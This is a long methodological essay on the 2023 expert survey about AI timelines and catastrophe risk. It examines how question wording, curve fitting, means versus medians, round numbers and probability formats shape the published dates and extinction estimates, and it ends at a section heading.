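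The third period for HLMI is 40 years because of a mistake. The surveyors meant to use 50 years, as they did elsewhere, but they made the error in an earlier round and kept it so that the rounds would match. If people do tend to give the same probabilities whatever years are listed, a list ending at 40 will produce earlier dates than one ending at 50, which slightly widens the gap between HLMI and FAOL. But this can't explain much of the gap, since the gap is 50 years in the fixed-probabilities framing, which has no list of years.

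### Extrapolating from a researcher's own field

Grace and colleagues also tried to estimate a date indirectly. They asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest and for how long. They then asked what fraction of the distance between the area's level when the respondent started and human-level performance had been covered in that time.

The calculation is a straight line:

total time = years worked in the area / fraction of the distance covered

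If a researcher has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the field has come a quarter of the way in that time, the estimate is 5 / 0.25, or 20 years. The median estimate was 19 years. Grace and colleagues compare this with the 24 years until an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the 93 years until an even chance of full automation of labor (FAOL). It is much closer to the HLMI figure.

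The printed formula, though, gives the total time from when a researcher started in the area to the milestone. The speech researcher has already worked for five of those 20 years, which leaves 15. The median respondent had spent five years in their area, so if the surveyors applied only the printed formula, the typical wait from 2023 would be closer to 14 years than to 19.

Extrapolating in a straight line also assumes that progress is steady. Sixty percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half. If progress keeps accelerating, the extrapolated dates will be too late.

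Both corrections make the date earlier, but a more serious problem would make it later. A median of 19 years means that half of the projections are longer than that, and HLMI requires machines to do everything. If speech recognition reaches human level in ten years and robotics in eighty, the date of HLMI depends on robotics. Some researchers also named a method, such as reinforcement learning, rather than a task, and a machine might master every task without that method ever getting very far.

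Grace and colleagues accept most of this and call the estimate very rough. They would still be surprised if most researchers expected their own field to reach human level at a very different time from everything else. This would not surprise me much, because the last few tasks could take much longer than the typical one. The extrapolation gives the early date some support but is not strong evidence against the late one.

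### Which answers the surveyors removed

Respondents make mistakes when they fill in three pairs of numbers, so the survey team needs rules for handling those mistakes. The table breaks down the answers about dates that the team removed in 2023.

| Reason for removal | Answers |
|---|---|
| Incomplete | 568 |
| Probability falls as time passes | 555 |
| Probabilities add up to 100%, from a person who gave falling probabilities elsewhere | 117 |
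| No numerical year | 95 |
| No numerical probability | 21 |

(A different passage in the same appendix gives slightly different counts of the people involved, 196 instead of 206 for falling probabilities.)

Most people who give lower probabilities for later dates have probably misunderstood the question. They think they have to divide 100% among separate periods, so by "60%, 30%, 10%" they mean the event will most likely happen in the first ten years.

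The rule catches this person but may miss another who makes the same mistake. Suppose a second respondent writes "10%, 30%, 60%" for 10, 20 and 40 years, where 60% is meant as the chance that the event happens between 20 and 40 years from now. These numbers rise, as they should in a proper answer, so the surveyors remove them only if the respondent gave falling probabilities on another question. Otherwise they read the answer as a 60% chance within 40 years, when the respondent meant 100%.

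People who misunderstand the question therefore tend to have their answers removed if they expect the event soon, but tend to stay in and look more sceptical than they are if they expect it later. Both errors make the fixed-years forecasts later. They might explain a little of the difference between the framings, but hardly all of it. Under 4% of answers were removed for falling probabilities or suspicious totals, although nobody can count the misunderstandings that went unnoticed.

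Other repairs are harmless. If someone wrote "2033" in a box meant for a number of years, the surveyors changed it to 10, and they changed "<20" to 20.

The survey kept answers such as "never" and "infinity" and entered them as 100,000,000 years. It did not then average the years, which would have given absurd results. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the mean number of years until an even chance of FAOL is about 784,000, and three answers of "never" among some 380 people are enough to make it that large. The median of the same answers is 70 years.

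Removing the "never" answers would have been worse, since it would have excluded the most sceptical people in the sample. Grace and colleagues say their results don't depend on the exact size of the number, and the way they combine the answers explains why.

### From three points to a curve

The surveyors can't directly average an answer of "20 years" with an answer of "30%", so they first turn each person's three points into a curve that gives a probability for every year, including years that nobody asked about.

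They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%, often with a long tail. The probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = (1 / Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*

The shape *k* controls how the curve bends, the scale *θ* stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. For each person, a computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make the curve pass as near as possible to the three points. If *pᵢ* is the probability the person gave for *tᵢ* years, it makes this sum as small as it can:

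Σ (*pᵢ* − *F*(*tᵢ*))²

For example, a respondent who gives the median HLMI answers puts the chance of HLMI at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9 gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those years, which is close enough for most purposes.

Other people's answers fit less well. The curve has two adjustable numbers and has to match three points, so it generally can't pass through all of them. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases it matches two points exactly and ignores the third. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

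The squared error hardly registers this, because 99.98% is only about ten percentage points from 90%. Adamczewski prefers the log loss,

−Σ [*pᵢ* log *F*(*tᵢ*) + (1 − *pᵢ*) log(1 − *F*(*tᵢ*))]

which grows very large when a curve turns a real doubt into near certainty. He also built more flexible curves that pass through all three points. He thinks that the squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers, and he notes that the earlier analyses never justified the choice of a gamma distribution.

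Such errors have almost no effect on the combined result. Most of the fits were acceptable to begin with, but Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the poor ones matter so little. He made his flexible curves with his own software, whose full workings are proprietary. That would be a bigger concern if the curves changed the result. The fitted curves themselves are public.

### Averaging the curves

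For each year, the surveyors then took the mean of everybody's probabilities. With *n* people, the averaged curve is

*F̄*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)]

and the published date is the year in which *F̄*(*t*) reaches 50%.

A small example shows what this does. Suppose Ben, Chloe and Dev each have an exponential curve, which is a gamma curve with *k* = 1. If *m* is the number of years until the person sees an even chance, the formula becomes

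*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

Ben's even chance comes at 10 years, Chloe's at 20 and Dev's at 200.

| Years from now | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 3% | 28% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 7% | 44% |
| 25.5 | 83% | 59% | 8% | 50% |
| 150 | 100% | 99% | 41% | 80% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 25.5 years. Chloe, the middle respondent, said 20 years. Averaging the three dates instead of the three curves would have given 77 years.

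If Dev changes his mind and writes "never", which the surveyors record as a hundred million years, his probability is practically zero throughout, and the averaged curve reaches 50% after 29 years. That is three and a half years later than when his answer was 200 years. Recording "never" as a thousand million years would add nothing more, because Dev's probability can't go below zero, so the surveyors can safely use such a strange number.

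Dev's forecast affects the average much more at higher probabilities. The average takes 150 years to reach 80%, while Chloe's own curve takes 46. By then Ben and Chloe are practically certain, so any further rise in the average has to come from Dev's curve. The same effect is larger in the real data. In Adamczewski's table of the earlier method's results, the averaged curve reaches 80% in 2110 for HLMI and in 2843 for FAOL.

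Probably few researchers had the twenty-ninth century in mind. The date is so late because a large minority think full automation is very far off, which holds down the average probability. At 2080 and 2100, the individual FAOL curves form two big clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. An average close to 50% at that point therefore reflects a divided group in which hardly anyone thinks the chances are even.

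### Taking the median instead

An alternative is to use the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year. In the small example, this always gives Chloe's curve, so the date is 20 years away. Adamczewski uses this method and points out that taking the median year for each probability gives the same answer.

In the survey data, the median curve starts below the averaged curve, then crosses it and stays above it. At first a few people who expect rapid progress raise the average, and later a few sceptics lower it. Neither group has much effect on the median, so the median curve rises more steeply and gives a narrower range of dates.

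Whether to ignore extreme answers depends on whether the people who gave them know something the others don't. Forecasters sometimes combine probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives extreme answers more influence than a simple mean does. For two people, this means multiplying their odds together and taking the square root. If they say 1% and 10%, the simple mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the first person instead thinks the event is a tenth as likely and says 0.1%, the simple mean barely drops, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.0%.

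That method responds sensibly to a well-founded 0.1%. But it doesn't work for this survey, because so many people's curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single 0% would make the combined probability zero. One could replace every extreme answer with a milder one, but the result would then depend on the replacement values. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean.

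### Which choices move the result

Adamczewski changed four things in all and gave his opinion of each.

| Change | Effect | His confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show how widely people's forecasts differ | High, on how readers understand the result | Very high |
| Combine HLMI and FAOL in one curve | High, on how readers understand the result | Moderate |
| Use the median instead of the mean | High, on the numbers | Very low |
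| Use curves that pass through all three points | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

Changing the gamma distributions is the most technical change and affects the 2047 date the least, so a critic of that date should focus mainly on how the question was worded.

With his changes, the combined curve gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Someone can therefore report the same survey as either "researchers see an even chance by 2047", which is the usual headline, or "researchers think it unlikely by 2048", without making an arithmetical error.

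Adamczewski combines the two milestones because he expects readers to remember only one number, whatever the surveyors do. He looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it shows clearly enough that most people quote the more exciting date when a survey gives two.

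He also has a good answer to the objection that such different results should never go into one curve. The earlier analyses already combined the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two. If combining them is wrong, four separate dates should have been published.

Still, I think Adamczewski goes too far in merging the milestones. The year 2073 comes from giving HLMI and FAOL equal weight, for no particular reason except that nobody knows the right weights. A merged date also hides the most useful finding from the two questions, that researchers' answers shift by decades when they are asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that one could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here, but that caveat should be in the main text.

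### Publishing a range

His case for giving a range is much stronger. He asks surveyors to report at least two points on the probability curve, not just the year it reaches 50%. For readers who want a one-sentence summary, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

The range from 2048 to 2103 expresses the middle respondent's uncertainty, but it is easy to confuse with disagreement among researchers. To show the disagreement, Adamczewski gives the answers of the middle half of respondents. Their probabilities of AI reaching the milestone by 2048 run from 1% to 60%, and their probabilities for 2103 run from 25% to 100%.

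The band in the original papers' charts covers only sampling error. A band holding 95% of the individual curves would be much wider, filling almost the whole chart.

A range also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. The 55-year range from 2048 to 2103 would be far wider if Adamczewski had used means instead of medians, and he has very little confidence in his choice between the two. On the averaged curves, the 20% and 80% points are 2031 and 2110 for HLMI, and 2051 and 2843 for FAOL. I would print both ranges with their 50% dates so that readers can see how widely they differ.

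A range is also more useful than a single year to anyone preparing for the event. The same averaged forecast that put HLMI at 2047 also gave it a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2027. A ministry that takes the survey seriously would want to know the earlier date first, because hearing only "2047" may lead it to conclude that it has more than twenty years to write its rules.

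## Asking how likely a catastrophe is

ESPAI's five-way question and its direct questions about extinction rest on different assumptions and draw different answers, even from the same people.

### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

The five-way question asks respondents how good or bad the overall effect of HLMI on humanity will be in the long run, assuming that HLMI will exist at some point. The options are "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

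This form shows how likely a respondent thinks both good and bad outcomes are. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 64% of respondents gave both extremes a probability above zero. The form can also reveal changes in optimism that a question about disaster alone would miss. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%.

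Readers can easily mistake the five medians for a typical researcher's view. For respondents at universities in 2023, the medians were 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5%, from best outcome to worst, a total of only 75%. Each person's answers added up to 100%, but the person who gave the median answer for one outcome usually did not give it for another. The five means do add up to 100%, so they are better for describing all the outcomes together.

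Newspapers also tend to drop the assumption that HLMI will exist. If *H* is the arrival of HLMI and *E* an extremely bad outcome from AI, the overall chance of *E* is

P(*E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* given *H*) + P(no *H*) × P(*E* given no *H*)

A researcher might think that HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, that it would bring a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that weaker AI would bring a 1% chance if HLMI never came. The survey question assumes HLMI will exist, so she answers 10%, although her overall estimate is 8.2%. A colleague who agrees with her about the dangers but gives HLMI only a 20% chance of existing also answers 10%, although his overall estimate is 2.8%. The assumption lets sceptics say what they think HLMI would do without believing it will exist, but their answers don't show how unlikely they think HLMI is.

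### One probability for one outcome

The direct questions are not conditional on HLMI arriving. Each respondent saw one of three versions. The general version covers any extinction-level outcome that future advances in AI cause, by any route and at any time. A narrower version covers only outcomes that result from people being unable to control advanced AI, which excludes, for example, a catastrophe in which a group uses a perfectly obedient system to design a lethal virus. The third version also covers any route, but only within the next 100 years.

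| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way, extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Direct, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Direct, loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Direct, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The difference between 51% and 41% is about 3.7 standard errors, too large for chance to explain, but some of it may be reasonable. The two versions differ in both the cause and the time limit, and a consistent person could think that people are more likely to lose control of AI eventually than to suffer any AI catastrophe in the next century. Comparing each version with the general one is more informative. The share for the 100-year version is 6 points lower, or 2.5 standard errors, and it should be lower because some of the risk may lie further off. Judging by the means, respondents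 placed almost nine tenths of the risk within the next 100 years. The share for the version about control is 4 points higher than for the general one. That difference is only 1.7 standard errors, but if the answers were consistent, the share could not be higher at all.

The five-way answers are also unexpectedly low, with a mean of 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome, against 16.2% on the general version. Unless respondents see a lot of danger in weaker AI, one would expect the five-way answers to be higher, because that question is conditional on HLMI and an "extremely bad" outcome can include disasters other than extinction or disempowerment.

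The number of options may account for part of this difference. Someone who has no idea and splits 100% evenly will put 20% on each of five outcomes, but 50% on a single outcome in a yes-or-no question. If one respondent in ten did this, they would add 2 points to the five-way mean and 5 points to the direct one, accounting for 3 of the 7 points between the means. The milder options probably matter too. Someone who imagines people living comfortably under permanent machine rule might call that "on balance bad" on the five-way question, then count it as disempowerment on the direct one.

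### Why loss of control draws higher answers

In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability given for a catastrophe caused by loss of control over AI was double the median for an AI catastrophe of any kind. Taken literally, these medians imply that one route to catastrophe is twice as likely as all routes combined.

Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the medians exaggerate the effect of the question's wording. On the general version, 47% of people gave an answer of at least 10%, and on the version about control, 51% did. That small difference doubled the median from 5% to 10% because it took the share past half.

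The gap between the means was 4.8 points in 2022 and 3.2 in 2023, which gives a better idea of the effect's size. Averaging the two rounds, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1, so the effect is probably real but modest.

Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed event more probable than a broader event that contains it. For example, people may rate an earthquake that causes a deadly flood as more likely than a deadly flood from any cause, because the earthquake helps them picture how the flood would happen. Similarly, the version of the question about control gives respondents one way a disaster could happen, while the general version leaves them to think of ways themselves.

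Spelling out causes can also lower people's estimates. When people learn the small probability of each way an outcome could happen, they can judge the outcome less likely, even if they also know the total probability. But ESPAI names a cause without giving its probability, so the conjunction fallacy seems more relevant.

Some respondents may have misread a crowded sentence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI and a 20% chance that such a loss would lead to an extinction-level outcome. The right answer is 8%. If he takes the loss of control for granted, he will write 20%, and if he reads only as far as "inability to control", he will write 40%. If just 5% of respondents wrote 40% instead of 8%, the mean would rise by 1.6 points, half of the gap in 2023.

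*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar contrast. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about a use of generative AI. Half the groups also read about a failure and judged how likely it or something like it was to happen. The other half thought of something that could go wrong and judged how likely that was. The design can reveal what people overlook. It is less suited to measuring how much a description raises an estimate, because people who invent their own failure are judging a different event, perhaps one they chose because it seemed likely.

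ESPAI could avoid that problem by asking everyone about the same event. All respondents would get the general version of the question, but a random half would first read a sentence naming loss of control, deliberate misuse and war as possible causes. If that half gave higher answers, naming causes would have to be the reason, since nothing else in the question had changed.

### Extinction or something like it

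AI Impacts included disempowerment in the direct questions because it was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people were still alive. This is sensible for deciding whether AI deserves serious attention, since it would be odd to count permanent subjugation as a good result.

However, when a question combines extinction and disempowerment, people with different worries can give the same answer. Suppose Farid and Greta both answer 10%. Farid gives 9% to a virus that kills everyone and 1% to disempowerment. Greta gives 1% to extinction and 9% to a future in which people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take any of them back. Farid will probably want strict controls on laboratories, which would do little about the danger that worries Greta.

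Few respondents may be like Farid. AI Impacts says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up a low share of the answers. Some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their comments, and in conversation researchers seem to worry more about problems other than extinction. This evidence is thin but consistent, so a headline that shortens the question to "risk of extinction" could be quite misleading. AI Impacts adds that the words "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind.

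Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined on the five-way question involved extinction or disempowerment, because the answers to it resembled those to the direct questions. The medians are close, but the means are 7 points apart. A shared median of 5% is also weak evidence that people had the same events in mind, especially when 5% is such a common answer.

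A surveyor could find out by adding a question after the existing one: "How much of that probability is for literal extinction?" Farid would write 9% and Greta 1%. The existing question wouldn't change, so its results could still be compared with earlier rounds. Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately from the start would be neater, but the results would no longer be comparable with earlier rounds, and people might give a higher total if they saw both possibilities listed.

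### Listening to people answer

Before sending out the survey, AI Impacts had people take it while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they were reaching their answers. Grace and colleagues report that the interviews to test the questions added in 2023 were with AI researchers and students.

Think-aloud testing is good at catching misunderstandings that surveyors can't detect from the answers alone. If a tester says, "Well, suppose we've lost control, then maybe 20%," the surveyor knows that the question needs rewriting. If the same person only typed 20%, the surveyor wouldn't see the assumption behind it. Other testers might assume that "future AI advances" means the next few years, or count a nuclear war in which AI played a minor part.

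The method works best for common mistakes. If a share *q* of people misread a question, the chance that at least one of *n* testers does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With ten testers, a mistake that one person in five makes will turn up 89% of the time, but a mistake that one person in twenty makes will turn up only 40% of the time. A mistake this rare can still move a mean, as the example of the 40% answers shows.

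Odd patterns in the answers sometimes reveal misunderstandings that interviews missed. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with only half as much of certain inputs, such as funding. They got many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question. Interviewing people before the survey is useful because nobody can be sure afterwards what respondents were thinking.

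Testing the wording can't help much when a person understands the question but has no definite number in mind. A test respondent who answers "very unlikely, so 5%" has understood the question, but she might be surprised to hear that her answer means a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe.

### Asking for 1 in X

An experiment with members of the public shows how much such an answer can change. It was part of a project in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe the debate in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). Their 2023 report on the project also covered a survey of 912 college graduates.

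The graduates first gave percentages. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers gave examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for each probability in the form "1 in X".

This time the median for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), a critique of another of the institute's surveys. The earlier estimate of 5% was 750,000 times higher, a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Grace and colleagues describe a gap of the same size in estimates of existential risk from AI.

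The researchers changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The examples may have led people to give very small numbers. Someone who has just read about lightning may feel that the end of humanity should be even less likely, and 1 in 15 million is a fiftieth of the chance in the lightning example.

The answer format could have the same effect even without examples. People who write percentages tend to think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and to express 1 in 15 million they would have to type 0.0000067%. With "1 in X" they need only add zeros. But this format is clumsy for large probabilities. If X is a whole number, nothing lies between 1 in 2 and 1 in 1, so a person who thinks the chance is 70% can't say so.

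The medians also don't show how many people's answers fell by such a large factor. Suppose 48% of the graduates first answered below 5%, and all of them then gave 1 in 15 million or less. Only another 2% of the sample would have had to drop from 5% or more to that level to produce the new median. The experiment shows that the median fell sharply, which is already a problem, but not that the typical person who wrote 5% meant practically zero.

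### Does 5% mean a much smaller number?

If AI researchers respond to questions about probability as the graduates did, the best-known figure from ESPAI might result almost entirely from asking for answers as percentages. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely and gives several reasons.

People who want to say 0.0001% but feel they should enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would choose 5. AI Impacts accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that this makes no difference to the median and hardly any to the mean.

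That is correct for someone who writes 1% and means one in a million, who is below the median either way. But the graduates' median was also 5%, and at least a few of them must have ended up far lower. It wouldn't take many researchers doing the same to lower the survey's median. AI Impacts can be sure only that about 55% of people answered 5% or more on the direct questions. The median could fall below 5% if slightly more than one respondent in twenty wrote 5% but would have given a smaller number in another format.

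AI Impacts' argument from the rest of the distribution is stronger. If people who answer 5% mean less than 1%, it is unclear what answers of 10% or 50% mean. Nearly half of the people who got the general version of the question answered 10% or more. It would be strange if they all meant tiny probabilities, or if many people truly put the risk above 10% but hardly anyone put it around 5%.

Some statistics would change more than others if low answers really meant zero. Suppose that everyone who answered below 10% on the general version meant zero, and that their answers averaged 3%. Correcting these answers, which make up 53% of the total, would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 14.6% and the median from 5% to zero. The share giving at least 10% would stay at 47%. Readers who worry about this problem therefore have reason to rely on that share and to be wary of the median.

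AI Impacts also says that, to its knowledge, the effect has been seen only once, but *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* mentions a similar result. Greenberg ran two surveys with the same wording, each with more than 200 people from the online labour market Mechanical Turk. The median answer was 1% in one survey and 0.00001% in the other.

Chance may explain this instability. Greenberg offered eighteen options, six of them below 1%. If about half of respondents choose a tiny probability and the other half choose 1% or more, the median could fall in either group. In a sample of 200, chance alone can move it by 7 percentiles in either direction. The Greenberg surveys therefore weaken the claim that huge swings are a one-off, but they also weaken the case against percentages, because they show that a median can swing by a factor of 100,000 even when the format stays the same.

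The answer options can also exclude a respondent's actual estimate. In a 2015 study by Randle and Eckersley, which the same article describes, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labeled "No chance, almost no chance". Anyone who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose a number ten thousand times higher than their estimate. ESPAI avoids this problem by letting respondents type any number.

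Respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those who had thought little. This is evidence against the idea that reflection and a few examples of rare events bring estimates down, but it isn't very strong. Some people think a lot about a danger because it already worries them, as Grace and colleagues note about a similar comparison, and reading about AI doesn't give anyone practice with small probabilities.

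Superforecasters do have that practice. In the tournament they put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. That is well below the researchers' 5%, though it also refers to a narrower event with an earlier deadline. It is still more than 50,000 times as high as 1 in 15 million. Skill with probabilities seems to go with lower estimates, but the difference is far smaller than six orders of magnitude.

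AI Impacts says that even if the effect proved to be common, the new answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. A rough check suggests that they aren't. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in the 78 years from the survey to 2100 would be about 1 in 13,000. The graduates' second median was more than a thousand times lower, even though the mammal figure makes no allowance for nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI. Humans are unusually widespread and resourceful, so perhaps the mammal figure is too high for us. But few people who typed "1 in 15 million" can have worked it out, and they may have been guessing as freely as when they typed "5%".

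AI Impacts' reply therefore rebuts the suggestion that the whole result is an illusion, but it doesn't show that researchers' median answer would still be 5% if the survey asked in another way. Researchers are used to numbers and may be harder to sway than the public, as Grace and colleagues suggest, but an example can sway them too.

### Round numbers and the choice of statistic

Many respondents probably answered exactly 5% on the five-way question. A person who writes 5% may think the probability is between 3% and 7%, or may just mean "small, but not zero". Similarly, an answer of 50% may be a careful estimate or may just mean "I don't know".

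A median that falls on such a popular number hardly moves. On the five-way question, it stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, while the mean fell by a third and the threshold share also fell. A report based only on the median would have shown no change in concern.

Threshold shares have the opposite weakness when the threshold is a round number. If a group's beliefs are spread evenly between 5% and 15%, half the group believes the risk is at least 10%. But if they all round their answers to the nearest 5%, everyone above 7.5% will answer 10% or 15%, and the survey will show 75% giving at least 10%. The share giving more than 10% will be only 25%. The mean and median are 10% both before and after rounding.

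Putting the threshold between popular answers solves this. In the example, 75% of people believe the risk is at least 7.5%, and the same share give an answer that high, whether or not they round. Few newspapers will want to print "at least 7.5%", but the surveyors could include it in a table so that readers can see whether rounding has much effect on the 10% figure.

The mean is less sensitive to rounding but depends heavily on a minority with very high estimates. If ten people in a hundred answer 90%, they contribute 9 points to the mean, more than half of the 16.2% on the general version. An official who wants to weigh a disaster by its probability has some reason to let a 90% answer count for more than a 10% one, but a journalist has no such reason when trying to find out what the ordinary researcher thinks.

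### Better ways to ask about small risks

*Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a forum discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's plans, describes work to measure how reliably people handle small probabilities and to find ways of asking that reduce their errors. An analyst who had measured each forecaster's skill could leave out the weakest or give them less weight, and see whether the estimates changed.

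The discussion also recommends comparative judgements, which avoid asking for a number straight away. A surveyor might ask whether an extinction-level outcome is more or less likely than throwing two sixes with a pair of dice (1 in 36). Those who say "less" would then compare it with ten heads in a row (about 1 in 1,000), then twenty (about 1 in a million). The method would quickly separate people who mean 5% from people who mean close to zero. The first comparison could pull answers towards its own probability, so different people should start with different comparisons.

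The institute has begun to study such problems in its panel of experts. Replying to the critique of that panel, one of the report's authors said that it includes tests of framing and of how forecasters enter their answers, with more results to come. The author also argued that the 1-in-X result is a problem of measuring low probabilities and should be treated separately from the effects of phrasing. This is partly right, because a better scale won't fix a badly worded question. But both problems make the published percentage less reliable for readers.

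Surveyors can also ask how firmly people hold their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey that used a five-point scale, from a pure guess to an answer that nothing would make the respondent change. If most of the ESPAI respondents who wrote 5% said they were purely guessing, that figure would deserve less attention than it gets.

The most useful experiment would repeat the 1-in-X test on AI researchers and vary the format and the examples separately. A sample of about 1,320 people, as many as answered the general version in 2023, could be split into four groups of 330, so that each format is tested with and without examples of rare events. Comparing percentages with "1 in X" would then put 660 people on each side, and the standard error of the difference in shares would be under 3 percentage points. If the share giving at least a 10% chance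 stayed near 47% in all four groups, AI Impacts could stop worrying about the percentage format. If the share fell to 10% in the "1 in X" groups, AI Impacts would have to print both figures, as it does with the two dates for human-level machines.

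## Asking how much concern a risk deserves

Instead of asking for a probability, surveyors can ask people to rate how worrying a danger is, agree or disagree with a statement about it, or say whether society should do more to prevent it. These questions are easier to answer, and they suit dangers with no clear moment of arrival, such as growing inequality. But people who choose the same answer may have very different beliefs about the danger.

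### Rating eleven scenarios

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 1,345 respondents said how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. They could answer "no concern", "a little concern", "substantial concern" or "extreme concern". The table gives the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" concern. It covers the five highest-scoring scenarios and one about jobs, which Grace and colleagues compare with opinion polls.

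| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as fake videos of real people | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |

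For every scenario, more than 30% of respondents chose one of the two highest levels of concern. Another 115 people added a danger of their own, and 75% of them gave it one of those two ratings. A high share is to be expected here, since few people would add something they thought harmless.

The ratings are good evidence that few AI researchers dismiss the danger of false information. The margin of error on the 86% is under 2 points. The ratings also allow some comparison between the scenarios, though chance could easily explain a gap as small as 73% versus 71%.

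The ratings are less useful for measuring priorities, because a respondent can rate all eleven scenarios "extreme" without having to choose among them. Asking for one main concern gives very different results, as in the O'Donovan survey, where only 3% named existential risk. To measure priorities, a survey could ask each person to divide 100 points among the scenarios.

### The same rating for opposite reasons

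Suppose Hana and Ivan both say that engineered viruses deserve "substantial concern". Hana thinks there is a 90% chance that some group will use AI to make one within thirty years, but she expects a clumsy attack that kills about 100 people. Ivan puts the chance at 1%, but he thinks the attack would kill 100 million.

Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives 90 expected deaths for Hana and a million for Ivan. Their fears also call for different precautions, since Hana's government should prepare hospitals for small outbreaks and Ivan's should focus on preventing a single attack that no hospital could handle. Yet the survey records the same answer for both. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether people found a scenario concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

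The wording of the scenarios makes the concern scores harder to interpret. AI was already making false information easy to spread in 2023, so respondents hardly had to consider whether that scenario would happen, and its high score may partly reflect this. In another scenario, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, which many respondents may have thought terrible but unlikely.

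Differently worded questions also describe scenarios of different severity. Grace and colleagues compare their 47% for economic powerlessness with polls of the American public. In a YouGov poll, 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 68% were concerned about mass unemployment, and in a Gallup poll, 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may consider the more extreme scenarios less likely. That could explain some of the differences, but Gallup asked what people expected rather than what worried them, and the public may disagree with researchers.

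### From "a little" to "substantial"

The four-point scale has no option for moderate concern. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 are very concerned about a scenario, 30 are moderately concerned and 30 are hardly concerned at all. The reported share with at least substantial concern would be 70% if all the moderately concerned people chose "substantial", but 40% if they all chose "a little". A surveyor could find out how much this matters by offering "moderate concern" to a random half of respondents.

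Turning the answers into numbers creates another problem, because nothing in the answers shows which numbers are right. If "no concern" counts as 0, "a little" as 1, "substantial" as 2 and "extreme" as 3, then a scenario that half the people rate "extreme" and half rate "no concern" has an average of 1.5. So does a scenario that people split evenly between "a little" and "substantial". But if "substantial" counts as 5 and "extreme" as 10, the first scenario averages 5 and the second averages 3.

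Grace and colleagues avoid averages, but the order of their scenarios still depends on which answers they count. Dangerous groups with powerful tools rank above inequality when "substantial" and "extreme" answers both count, but below it when only "extreme" answers do.

### Concern about deepfakes and a 5% chance of extinction

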